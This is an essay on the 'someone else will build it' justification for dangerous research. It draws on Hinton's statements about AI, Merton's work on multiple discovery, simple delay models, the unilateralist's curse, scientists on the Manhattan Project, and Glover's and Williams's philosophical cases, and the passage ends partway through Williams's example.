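# "If I don't build it, someone else will": why scientists pursue machines that could replace people

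## What the argument says and the forms it takes

The replacement argument is "if I don't build it, someone else will, so I may build it", or in a stronger version, "so I should". People who fear a technology use this argument to explain why they work on it anyway. They have long applied it to weapons, more recently to dangerous biology, and now often to artificial intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules) underlies current AI, gave a version of it in May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his life’s work* (2023).

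Hinton gave reporters a different account in December 2024, when he was in Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in physics. He said he felt no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he shouldn't do. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier because superintelligence (AI that surpasses the smartest humans) was coming faster than he had expected.

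Only the first of these two remarks is the replacement argument. In 2023 Hinton said that other people would have done the work in his place. His 2024 defence was based on what he himself had known, and it would hold even if nobody else had ever worked on neural networks.

### Two ways to replace people

A machine can replace people in two senses. Displacement means that machines take over work that people were paid to do. Succession means that machines take humanity's place as the beings that control the future. (The "replacement" in the argument's name is neither of these: it is one builder stepping in for another.)

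Hinton worries about both job loss and succession. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he listed the loss of many jobs among the short-term risks and said the gains from higher productivity would go to some people while others lost their work. A year later, Ma reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (2025) that Hinton expected AI to become able to "replace many other jobs" during 2026. He listed succession as a longer-term problem. He guessed there was a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within five to twenty years, and he called it crazy to be sure either that all would be well or that the machines would take over.

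The replacement argument works differently for job displacement and for succession. Job losses vary in number and timing. If one firm holds back and its rival needs another year, some people keep their wages for that year, which is a real gain to them even if the jobs eventually go. Succession would be more like a single event, and once it had happened, it would hardly matter to anyone but the builders whose machine had caused it. The claim that "the outcome would be the same anyway" is therefore easier to believe about the end state of succession than about displacement, though it is also much less consoling when applied to succession.

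### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises.

1. If I refrain, another will build the same thing.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if I had built it.
3. Nothing I can do, including coming to an agreement with rivals, would change that.
4. An act that leaves the outcome no worse is permissible.

The argument concludes, "Therefore I may build it." Premise 1 is the replacement premise. The first three premises are factual, so evidence about rivals, markets and treaties can count for or against them. The fourth is a moral claim, which such evidence can't settle. Anyone who thinks it matters who does a harmful thing, as well as whether it happens, will reject this premise.

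In conversation, people tend to offer premise 1 alone. Hinton did this in 2023, and again when he later told the BBC that AI "would have been developed without me" (The Indian Express, *‘They will wipe us out’*). Premise 1 proves very little by itself. A thief can't justify taking a purse just by showing that a second thief was waiting to take it. He would also have to show that the victim ends up no poorer than if the second thief had taken it, and that nothing else matters.

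Premise 1 also lacks a date. "Someone else will build it" may mean next month or in thirty years, and the difference matters unless delay has no value. Hinton, who puts his own effect at "a week or two", can perhaps ignore this, but others may not be able to.

The argument is also harder to sustain when it is only probable that someone else will build the technology. Let H be the harm if I build it, H′ the harm if somebody else does, and p the chance that somebody else does if I refrain. The expected harm of refraining is p × H′, so building makes matters no worse in expectation only if H is no greater than p × H′. Suppose the technology will eliminate a million jobs whoever builds it, and I am 90% sure that someone else would. Refraining then means an expected loss of 900,000 jobs, which is 100,000 fewer than if I build. The expected losses would be equal only if the other builder's version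 eliminated about 1.11 million jobs. Equal harm under premise 2 is therefore enough only if premise 1 is certain. A builder who is only fairly sure that someone else would step in must also believe that the other builder would do more harm.

Premise 3 probably deserves more attention than the other premises, but it gets the least. Without it, the argument compares only building the machine and quietly declining to. A scientist with a reputation can also refuse in public, persuade colleagues, press for a law, or propose to a rival that both stop, and premise 3 is the claim that all of these would fail.

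In November 2026 Hinton said it might turn out that humans would have been better off never developing AI, as Booth reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). This is consistent with his older remark that "somebody else would have", which was about what a single researcher could have changed, while the newer one is about what all of us together should have done. Premise 3 separates the two questions, because it amounts to the claim that no individual can bring about collective action. Hinton does not act as if he believes that about the future. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. If such a body worked, "someone else will" would no longer be true of whatever it forbade. He is not especially hopeful about the near term, however. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would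 have been better off never developing it’* includes his warning that proper regulation may have to wait for a serious accident.

### Four forms

People draw at least four different conclusions from the replacement premise, and the conclusions do not need the same support.

The *no-difference form*, set out above, holds that building is permissible because the outcome would be the same anyway. For example, a programmer might write software that will replace a call centre's staff, on the grounds that another contractor would otherwise have delivered it by the summer. This form needs all four premises, though for premise 2 it is enough that the outcome would be no better or worse if someone else built the software. It supports only the conclusion that the programmer may take the contract, not that he ought to.

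According to the *worse-builder form*, one should build because whoever would otherwise do it would do more harm. For example, a laboratory that thinks its rivals are careless trains the most powerful model itself so that careful people will control it. Premises 1 and 3 stay the same. Premise 2 has to be stronger, because nobody has a reason to build if the other builder would do only equal harm. Premise 4 also has to be stronger, something like "one ought to do what reduces the harm". The argument also requires, as the list does not, that the careful laboratory's work keep the careless one from building, or at least hold it back. If both build, the careful laboratory has only added another dangerous machine. In the case of succession, if the feared harm is the permanent loss of human control, a careless builder can make that loss more likely but hardly worse, so the argument depends on a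 difference between two probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

In the *defensive form*, which governments use, one must have the technology because a rival will have it too. A state orders a hydrogen bomb, for example, because it expects its enemy to get one. The rival builds one whether or not the state does, instead of taking its place as the builder, so the expected result is two arsenals rather than one. That may well be worse for the world, so premise 4 cannot support the conclusion, and the defender has to appeal to a right or duty to protect his own people. Premise 2 becomes the claim that the worst position is to be the only side without the weapon. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, because if the two sides could agree to abstain, neither would need the bomb.

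J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, discussed these premises in testimony in April 1954 (transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee of government advisers that unanimously opposed an all-out American effort to build the hydrogen bomb. He recalled that the committee had thought Soviet atomic work "quite imitative", and that the United States should therefore avoid setting the pace. This view denies premise 1 in its defensive form, because it implies that the rival's bomb would depend partly on one's own. By 1954 Oppenheimer had lost confidence in it and thought it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to stop the Russians from going ahead. He still held that everyone would have been somewhat safer if neither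 side had built the weapon. He had changed his mind about the facts but not about which outcome was better, which is a coherent but uncomfortable position.

Companies are more likely to use the *competitive-loss form*, according to which refraining harms the one who refrains and protects nobody. If a firm shelves a product that would put translators out of work, its customers go to a competitor and the translators lose their jobs anyway. This form uses premises 1 to 3 and adds the claim about harm to the one who refrains. It can then replace premise 4 with a weaker moral premise, roughly that nobody has to make a large sacrifice that helps no one. Someone might think the product is wrong and still think it too much to ask the firm to ruin itself when that would help no one. But the argument then depends on the size of the sacrifice, so it is stronger for a company that would go bankrupt than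 for a researcher who could quickly find another well-paid job.

People can easily switch from one form to another in the middle of a discussion, and this can protect a bad argument. If a critic shows that a laboratory is no more careful than its rivals, the worse-builder form fails. The laboratory can fall back on the no-difference form, which requires only that it be no worse than its rivals, but it then has to give up the claim that people benefit when it builds the machine instead of a rival.

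### Justification, excuse and motive

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. A successful justification shows that an act was right, or at least permissible, as when someone breaks a neighbour's window to get a child out of a fire. A person who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but argues that they are less to blame for it, for example because they were sleepwalking when they broke the window.

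The four premises lead to a justification, because if they are true, the builder did nothing wrong. Hinton, however, called the argument an "excuse" and said he consoled himself with it. Someone who thought the argument justified his work would have little to be consoled about, though Hinton may have been speaking wryly.

An excuse usually shows that a person did not know what they were doing or could not help it. The replacement premise, that someone else would build the machine, shows neither. The competitive-loss form comes closest to an excuse, because severe pressure can reduce blame even when it does not make the act right.

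In a conversation in December 2025, Hinton gave two reasons for not feeling very guilty about helping to develop AI. He said that at the time he thought AI would be mainly good, for productivity, health care and education, and that he "wasn't very aware of the risks", as Sun reported in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025). He also said that choosing other work would not have made much difference. The first reason, ignorance, is a real excuse, and the second is the replacement premise. He gave them together, but either could be true without the other.

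Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* argues that scientists whose research has both helpful and harmful uses cannot excuse themselves simply by saying they never intended the harmful ones, if those were easy to foresee. By that standard, Hinton can plead ignorance fairly convincingly for his work in the 1980s, but much less so for his work after 2015. In the Nobel interview, he recalled that Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than people would be the end of us, and said that he himself had always thought superintelligence was a long way off. So the warning was available, and he mainly misjudged the timing. By 2015 at the latest, he also foresaw that AI would be misused. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports him telling Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence,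 that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". He stayed at Google until 2023.

Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research at all. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

This answer distinguishes a motive, which moved someone at the time, from a reason given afterwards, which may be sound but have played no part in the decision. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would have stopped on learning that nobody else was going to build the thing. It seems that Hinton would not have. In the Nobel interview he traced his interest to about 1965, when a school friend suggested that the brain might store memories the way a hologram stores an image. For a long time afterwards, almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were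 nonsense, so it is hard to believe that fear of a rival kept him working on them.

The replacement argument can be true even if the person using it has other motives, but the motive affects what we should expect builders to do. A binding agreement with rivals should stop builders who act because those rivals would otherwise get there first, but it will stop those who act from curiosity or for money only so far as somebody enforces it. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026), Rogelberg reported Hinton saying that researchers and companies do not have the long-run result of AI at the top of their minds. In the November 2026 interview, Hinton said he believed that the heads of the big companies understood the risks and would rather have the money. This is weak evidence because it is one man's guess about other people's minds, though he did work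 among them for a decade.

### Two arguments that resemble it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own, each step following from the last whatever anyone chooses. It sounds like the replacement premise but is much stronger. The replacement premise depends on people's choices, since it holds that someone else will build the thing because they want to. It would be false if the others wanted something different or accepted a treaty, whereas a determinist thinks a treaty could make no difference. Speakers do not always make clear which view they mean. A WNYC Studios interview with Hinton is titled *Geoffrey Hinton: “It’s Far Too Late” to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, and "too late" could mean that no human decision could ever have stopped it, or just that too many people are now committed to it.

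Determinism also gives a builder no reason to build. If the technology will arrive whatever anyone chooses, the builder can decline to work on it with a clear conscience. Oppenheimer more sensibly treated inevitability as a matter of degree, to be estimated case by case. He testified that one factor in such a decision is "the extent to which this is an inevitable step anyway", and he listed it alongside how good the weapon is and what the enemy is likely to do.

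The other claim that resembles this argument is that some problems are too interesting to leave alone. Oppenheimer made its best-known statement, which Hinton's "too sweet" echoes. He was explaining why his committee, having opposed the crash programme in 1949, never raised the moral question again. The President had settled the policy in January 1950 by deciding to go ahead, but the physics had changed as well. In 1949 the members had a single doubtful design in mind, and by early 1951 there were much better ideas, chiefly Edward Teller's. Oppenheimer said he could not well imagine their report having the same tone if they had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", he said, and you argue about what to do with it after the technical success.

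This fits badly with what he had said earlier in the same testimony, that the committee's objection in 1949 was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". If so, a better design should have made the objection more urgent, but by his own account it would have weakened it. There is also no rival in the remark about sweetness. Without the Soviet Union, the defensive form and every other version of "someone else will" would fail, but Teller's design would be just as attractive.

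## Whether someone else really would build it

The replacement premise involves predicting whether anyone else would build the technology, when, and in what form. The call-centre programmer may be right that another contractor would eventually deliver the software. But he could be wrong about the date by five years, and the rival's version might handle only the simplest calls and leave half the staff in work.

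### Discoveries made more than once

Scientists working independently often make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them, and he cited a list of about 150 that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. He thought a discovery became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough researchers were paying attention to the problem. In 1961, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation.

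Some multiple discoveries are hard to attribute to researchers hearing about each other's work. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, reports that the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for adding up powers, appeared in a Japanese work by Takakazu Seki in 1712 and in a Swiss one by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the men had worked independently.

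The case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, comes closer to testing premise 1. Many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other people later made them again without knowing about his work, as if he had never done it.

This evidence is limited because it includes only discoveries that somebody made. Merton himself wrote that we know which scientists found the answer, but usually not how many others worked on the same question and failed, so we do not know how many people of what ability it takes to make success likely in a given time. If their number falls, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was arguing against research funders who thought it wasteful to pay several teams to work on one problem, but the point applies equally to scientists who avoid a problem because it frightens them. A list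 of multiples also has no denominator, so however long it gets, it can't show what share of all discoveries a second person would have made.

As the historian of science John Hedley Brooke summarises it, Merton's view was that even a discovery made only once would have been made by someone else if the discoverer had not got there first. The evidence is how anxiously scientists try to publish first, since people do not hurry unless they think someone is behind them. This is plausible for Charles Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace nearly beat to the theory of evolution. But the claim is hard to disprove, because once a result is published, rivals have good reason to stop, and we never find out whether they would have succeeded. Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", a phrase Whitty quotes.

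Merton's most detailed data concern disputes over who made a discovery first. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970), he reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, and found that these disputes had become less common. Scientists strenuously contested 92% of the multiples from before 1700, 72% of those from the eighteenth century, 59% from the second half of the nineteenth and 33% from the first half of the twentieth. Merton interpreted this to mean that scientists had come to accept that "any discovery is apt to be made by others as well as themselves". If he was right, belief in the replacement premise spread among scientists long before anyone used it to defend a weapon. Their belief doesn't show that the premise is true, though, and the decline may have another cause, such as journals that recorded more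 reliably who had published when.

Multiples also differ in how far apart the discoveries come. Merton tells how the mathematician Norbert Wiener sent off a short note on potential theory, then learned that a French rival, Bouligand, had deposited the same results in a sealed envelope one day earlier. At the other extreme, Whitty mentions a pair of theorems about the surfaces and volumes of rotating shapes, which Pappus found around the year 300 and European scholars found again in the early seventeenth century. Both cases support "someone else will", but a person who holds back for the sake of people alive now would care a good deal whether the delay was a day or about thirteen centuries.

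Someone else might also build a different version. In 1954 two Americans, Ford and Fulkerson, reported a theorem about the greatest flow that a network can carry. Two years later, in Bratislava, Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version of it. A historian can reasonably count the two results as the same discovery, but a restricted version of a weapon might be much less dangerous than the full one.

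Whitty also suggests that multiples should be rare when a result depends on what he calls "big machinery". His example is a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. A doctoral student, Tom Fowler, proved it in 1998 with a long and difficult method that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered, and Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year. By analogy, we should trust premise 1 less when the work needs skills or equipment that few people have. This barrier may not last, however. Whitty notes that in two such areas of mathematics, specialists quite quickly published guides that let outsiders use the machinery.

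If one scientist holds back, someone else is also more likely to make the same discovery than to build the same machine. One person with a pencil may be able to prove a theorem, but a machine needs continued funding, and some technologies were never built even though people understood them well.

### How much one departure delays

In the December 2025 conversation that Sun reported, Hinton estimated that AI would have come "a week or two" later without him. He said that many people had developed AI together, whereas he thought things would have been delayed a lot without Newton or Einstein. Merton would have agreed about the contrast, because he thought that others would eventually have made even a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them all.

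A simple model can help judge an estimate like this. Suppose n teams are trying to build a machine, and each succeeds at random at a rate of 0.1 a year, so a team working alone would take ten years on average. The teams' rates add up to 0.1n a year, so the expected wait for the first success is 10/n years. Now suppose one team leaves.

| Teams at the start | Expected wait | Expected wait if one leaves | Chance of success within five years | The same chance if one leaves |
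|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 63% | 39% |
| 5 | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 92% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year 41 days | 99.3% | 98.9% |

When one of n teams leaves, the added delay is the original wait divided by n − 1. The wait doubles if there were two teams and grows by about a ninth if there were ten. "Someone else will" may be equally true in both cases, in that the machine eventually gets built, but leaving adds five years to a five-year wait in the first case and 41 days to a one-year wait in the second.

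Those 41 days are an average. Nine times out of ten, one of the other nine teams would have been first anyway, so the departure changes nothing. One time in ten, the team that left would have won, and everyone waits another year and 41 days on average. A builder who says "my leaving would probably make no difference" can therefore be right and still, by staying, give up a one-in-ten chance of a delay averaging more than a year.

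The model assumes that the teams have equal rates and work independently, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If one of ten teams supplies half of the combined rate, its departure doubles the wait from one year to two. The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to how much delay a leading team's departure would cause. This matters because leading laboratories have the most occasion to use the argument.

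Dependence between teams can lengthen or shorten the delay caused by one team leaving. If the others rely on results that the departing team would have published, they slow down. They may also slow down because they have one fewer competitor. If they hire the departing team's staff, they speed up, and the delay may vanish. If all the teams are stuck on the same missing idea, ten teams don't provide ten separate chances of success, so losing one matters less than the table suggests.

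The result also depends on the assumption that success comes at random, which suits a search for an idea better than a construction job. If the work is mostly engineering with a known schedule, the leader's departure delays it only by the gap between the first team and the second. If the leader would finish in four years and the runner-up in four and a half, the delay is six months, whether two teams are working or twenty. The model also assumes that somebody eventually succeeds as long as one team remains, so it leaves out the possibility that the remaining team would lose its funding or become afraid to continue. Nor does it cover what happens if many teams leave at once.

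Suppose the field took forty years, or 2,080 weeks, and its researchers contributed equally to a shared effort. The same formula applies when people pool their work, so Hinton's figure implies about 1,040 researchers if the delay is two weeks, or about 2,080 if it is one. That may be a fair count of the people involved, but it makes Hinton an average member of the group, which is hard to reconcile with his Nobel Prize. If he was worth ten average researchers out of a thousand, the delay would be about 21 weeks. Nobody can check his figure, which may reflect modesty or a preference for a number that leaves him with little to regret.

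His estimate also leaves out how few people worked on neural networks for much of his career. Merton's warning about small numbers applies especially to those years. Losing one researcher in 2015 would probably have mattered little in a crowded field, but losing one in 1985 might have mattered much more, especially if his students had then gone elsewhere. The estimate also covers only when capable machines would arrive, not what form they would take. Without its early believers, the field might have reached them by another route, with different dangers, or later, with better tools for controlling them, but it might equally have done worse.

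Even a two-week delay adds up across many workers. If machines are going to displace a million people, the delay gives them two million more weeks of paid work in total, or about 38,000 years. It also postpones any benefits of the machines by two weeks, so it may not be worthwhile overall. But that is a different argument from saying that the delay is negligible.

### When anyone can act alone

There is another reason to expect someone else to go ahead, even if nobody is greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference,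 and soon everybody knows.

The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several people can take a step alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of how much good it would do. Some will estimate too high and others too low. The group's average may be quite accurate, but the person with the highest estimate decides whether the step is taken. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the truth.

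In their model, each of N people estimates the value of the step as its true value, V, plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, each person wrongly acts with probability p, and the chance that at least one of the N does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. Then p is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten, although all of them mean well and nobody is biased.

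Bostrom and colleagues' model supports the claim that someone else would build it, at least as a forecast. If a dozen laboratories could each release a dangerous tool and eleven think it unwise, the twelfth may well release it. The model leaves out the money and reputation that real builders stand to gain, which should make it more likely that one of them acts. But it also assumes that builders make errors independently, which tends to overstate that likelihood. People in one field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may hold only three or four separate opinions.

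The likelihood that someone else will go ahead does not justify doing it first, because in the model the person who goes ahead is making a mistake. Suppose one of the four people in the example has correctly judged that the step is harmful. There is about a 40% chance that one of the other three will take it anyway. If she takes it because "someone else will", she makes the harm certain.

A person who believes that the step is good has a different reason to hesitate. Her estimate of its value affects the outcome only if nobody else is willing to act, and in that case it is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be if the step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone looks at the evidence. With two people, each should act only if she puts the value above 0.54 instead of zero, and with four the threshold rises to 1. They recommend a "principle of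 conformity", under which people who could act alone do so less readily, for example by talking first or by giving weight to the others' judgment.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support it. Some people who ignored the consensus of their day did a lot of good, and the principle would have discouraged them too. This is a fair objection to deferring to others as a general rule. But it doesn't help someone who uses the replacement argument, because that person usually agrees with the majority that the technology is dangerous and proposes to build it anyway.

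Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 he noticed that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction, and with it an enormous explosion, might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project.

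The curse explains why the idea was unlikely to stay secret, since a single person could reveal it. It is much less useful for judging whether Germany would really make a bomb, because only a government could build one.

### The German bomb

Leo Szilard, a physicist of Jewish descent, probably did more than anyone to start work on the atomic bomb, and he did it because he feared that Germany would get one. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, says that Szilard pressed for the research from 1935 until the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, began in 1942. He worried about the Nazis' political ambitions and what they intended for the Jews, and above all about the ties between Germany's talented scientists and its military. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, his fear must have seemed well founded.

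Rotblat started from the same fear. In a 1985 passage quoted by The Independent, he recalled that when he first thought of the bomb, he was afraid that "someone would put the idea into practice", and that it did not occur to him that he would be the one to do it. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces the justification he then worked out. He told himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using the bomb was for the other side to have it too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany. This is a purely defensive form of the argument, and it includes a prediction that the Allied bomb would serve only as a deterrent, as well as a prediction about what a rival would do.

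German physicists had similar worries. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that they grew increasingly anxious about an American bomb, none more than Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project. Each side could have pointed to the other as the "someone else" who would build the bomb.

But the German work never became a serious attempt to produce a weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research, much of it on reactors, but never organised it into an industrial programme like the American one. Forge goes too far when he says Germany never had a bomb programme, since the Germans had looked into the possibility, though that was very far from building a bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of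 the Atomic Bomb*, notes that teams in many countries foresaw what the bomb could mean and tried to make it real. Anyone who treated all those teams as equals in the delay formula would have expected a second bomb to follow the first much sooner than it did.

The Allies took a long time to learn that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Heisenberg's presence in Germany kept them afraid of one, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence operation, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. Some signs may have been available much earlier. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 the British knew, from a source at a Norwegian plant, that its heavy water (a material for reactors) was going to only two addresses in Germany, a physics institute and a quinine factory. It takes this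 as confirmation that the German work was still exploratory, and says the British failed to tell the Americans. This is a popular history, and the inference is fairly weak, because a serious project might also begin with two small shipments. By late 1944, Rotblat had learned at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, that the Germans had given up long before.

In 1939 it would have been hard to fault anyone for believing in a German bomb. The defensive form of the argument also requires much less than certainty, since even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to prepare. But people who rely on such a belief to justify years of work on a terrible weapon should keep checking it and be willing to stop if it turns out to be false. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed for about two years after the Germans had decided against a large programme.

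Rotblat had doubts before he left the project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He also reasoned that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. He stayed because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

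Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Yet Rotblat says that fear of Germany had been the main motive of many of his colleagues. When he asked some of them why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to wait for the test to show whether the calculations were right, and only then join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all three groups to have a social conscience, but thought that most of the scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

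None of those reasons involves a rival builder. The hope of ending the war with Japan was a serious argument, but it was a new one, and it would have applied even if Germany had never worked on fission. So the belief that someone else would build the bomb seems to explain why most of these scientists began, but not why they continued. This evidence is imperfect because it comes from one man's memory of private conversations, some of them held long afterwards, and he had reason to see the question in moral terms. Security officers also forbade him to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving, so his colleagues did not know there was an example to follow.

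According to Forge, Szilard and a number of others who stayed on the project also thought it had lost its rationale, and in June 1945 they argued in the Franck Report for demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and used two bombs on Japanese cities. Rotblat had imagined a deterrent that nobody would ever use, but that plan lasted only as long as the scientists' reasons coincided with the government's.

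Groves's remark suggests that the premise can survive the loss of a rival if people find another one. The Soviet Union did build a bomb. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), Stalin had authorised a project in 1942, and spies, chiefly Klaus Fuchs, gave the Russians detailed information about the American work. The bombing of Hiroshima then led Stalin to increase the project's resources massively. Someone at Los Alamos who said in 1944 that the Russians would build a bomb anyway would have been right, but the work there was helping them to do it, and its success gave them a reason to hurry.

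## Whether making no difference makes it permissible

Anyone at Los Alamos who predicted a Russian bomb was right, but being right about a rival does not settle whether one may do the work oneself. That depends on premise 4, the claim that an act is permissible if it leaves the outcome no worse. The fairest way to test this premise is to grant premise 1 completely and suppose that somebody else will build much the same thing at much the same time.

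### The weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His first example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone else is always willing to do their work, and few of us would take it seriously from them. Yet he thinks consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, would find it very hard to answer.

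Glover separates the "someone else will" argument from a similar one, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each eating one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of 100 plates, which hold 100 beans each. The villagers go hungry again, although no bandit has taken enough from anyone to be noticed. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which here comes to one lunch per bandit. Displacement can work the same way. If 100 companies each sell a tool that does 1% of the work of each of 100 clerks, no single tool eliminates a job, but together they eliminate 100 jobs.

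This reply works against "my part is tiny" but not against "someone else will". If one bandit holds back but another eats the beans he leaves, the villagers gain nothing.

Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if scientists took such jobs only when equally qualified people would otherwise take them, there would be no more weapons scientists than before. We could leave other people's behaviour out of the description, but that can lead to disaster. For example, a state might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and then be destroyed because no others had disarmed.

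Glover also rejects the appeal to fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, he argues, but not voting doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, replies that people who care about fairness may think unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody. That objection might apply to the weapons scientist, who collects a salary that other people gave up on principle.

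Glover finds a more promising objection in the consequences that the scientist has left out. "Someone else will do it" covers only the weapons work. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, whereas a rival candidate who misses out on the weapons job may not care whether his next project is useful. Refusing on principle may also make such work slightly less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job could also affect his character. Glover imagines him working as slowly as he can without getting fired, and doubts that anyone could keep up the deceit for years without it spreading to the rest of his life. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question about this argument, adds that two people might do the same unavoidable injury with different results, because one has a weaker character and would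 go on to commit further injustices.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people abandon it. Refusals within a profession might spread in a similar way, though Glover says we often can't tell even roughly where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

These considerations do not always defeat the argument. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might have had a great effect, but most people attract much less attention. Glover thinks the argument may succeed for an obscure, poor scientist who supports a large family and has almost no chance of finding other work. If it does, he thinks we should accept it instead of looking for an absolute prohibition. It is less clear how often side effects defeat the argument, because the Polish text uses "sometimes" and the English abstract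 printed with it uses "often".

Glover adds on the last page that when the argument does succeed, it may be better not to publish the fact, presumably because other people would use it carelessly. By his criteria, the person with the best claim to the argument is someone unknown who keeps quiet about it. This is awkward for its best-known users, such as Hinton, who gave his version to the New York Times.

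### George the chemist

Two years before Glover's paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a scientist in a similar position in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a book written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with more zeal.

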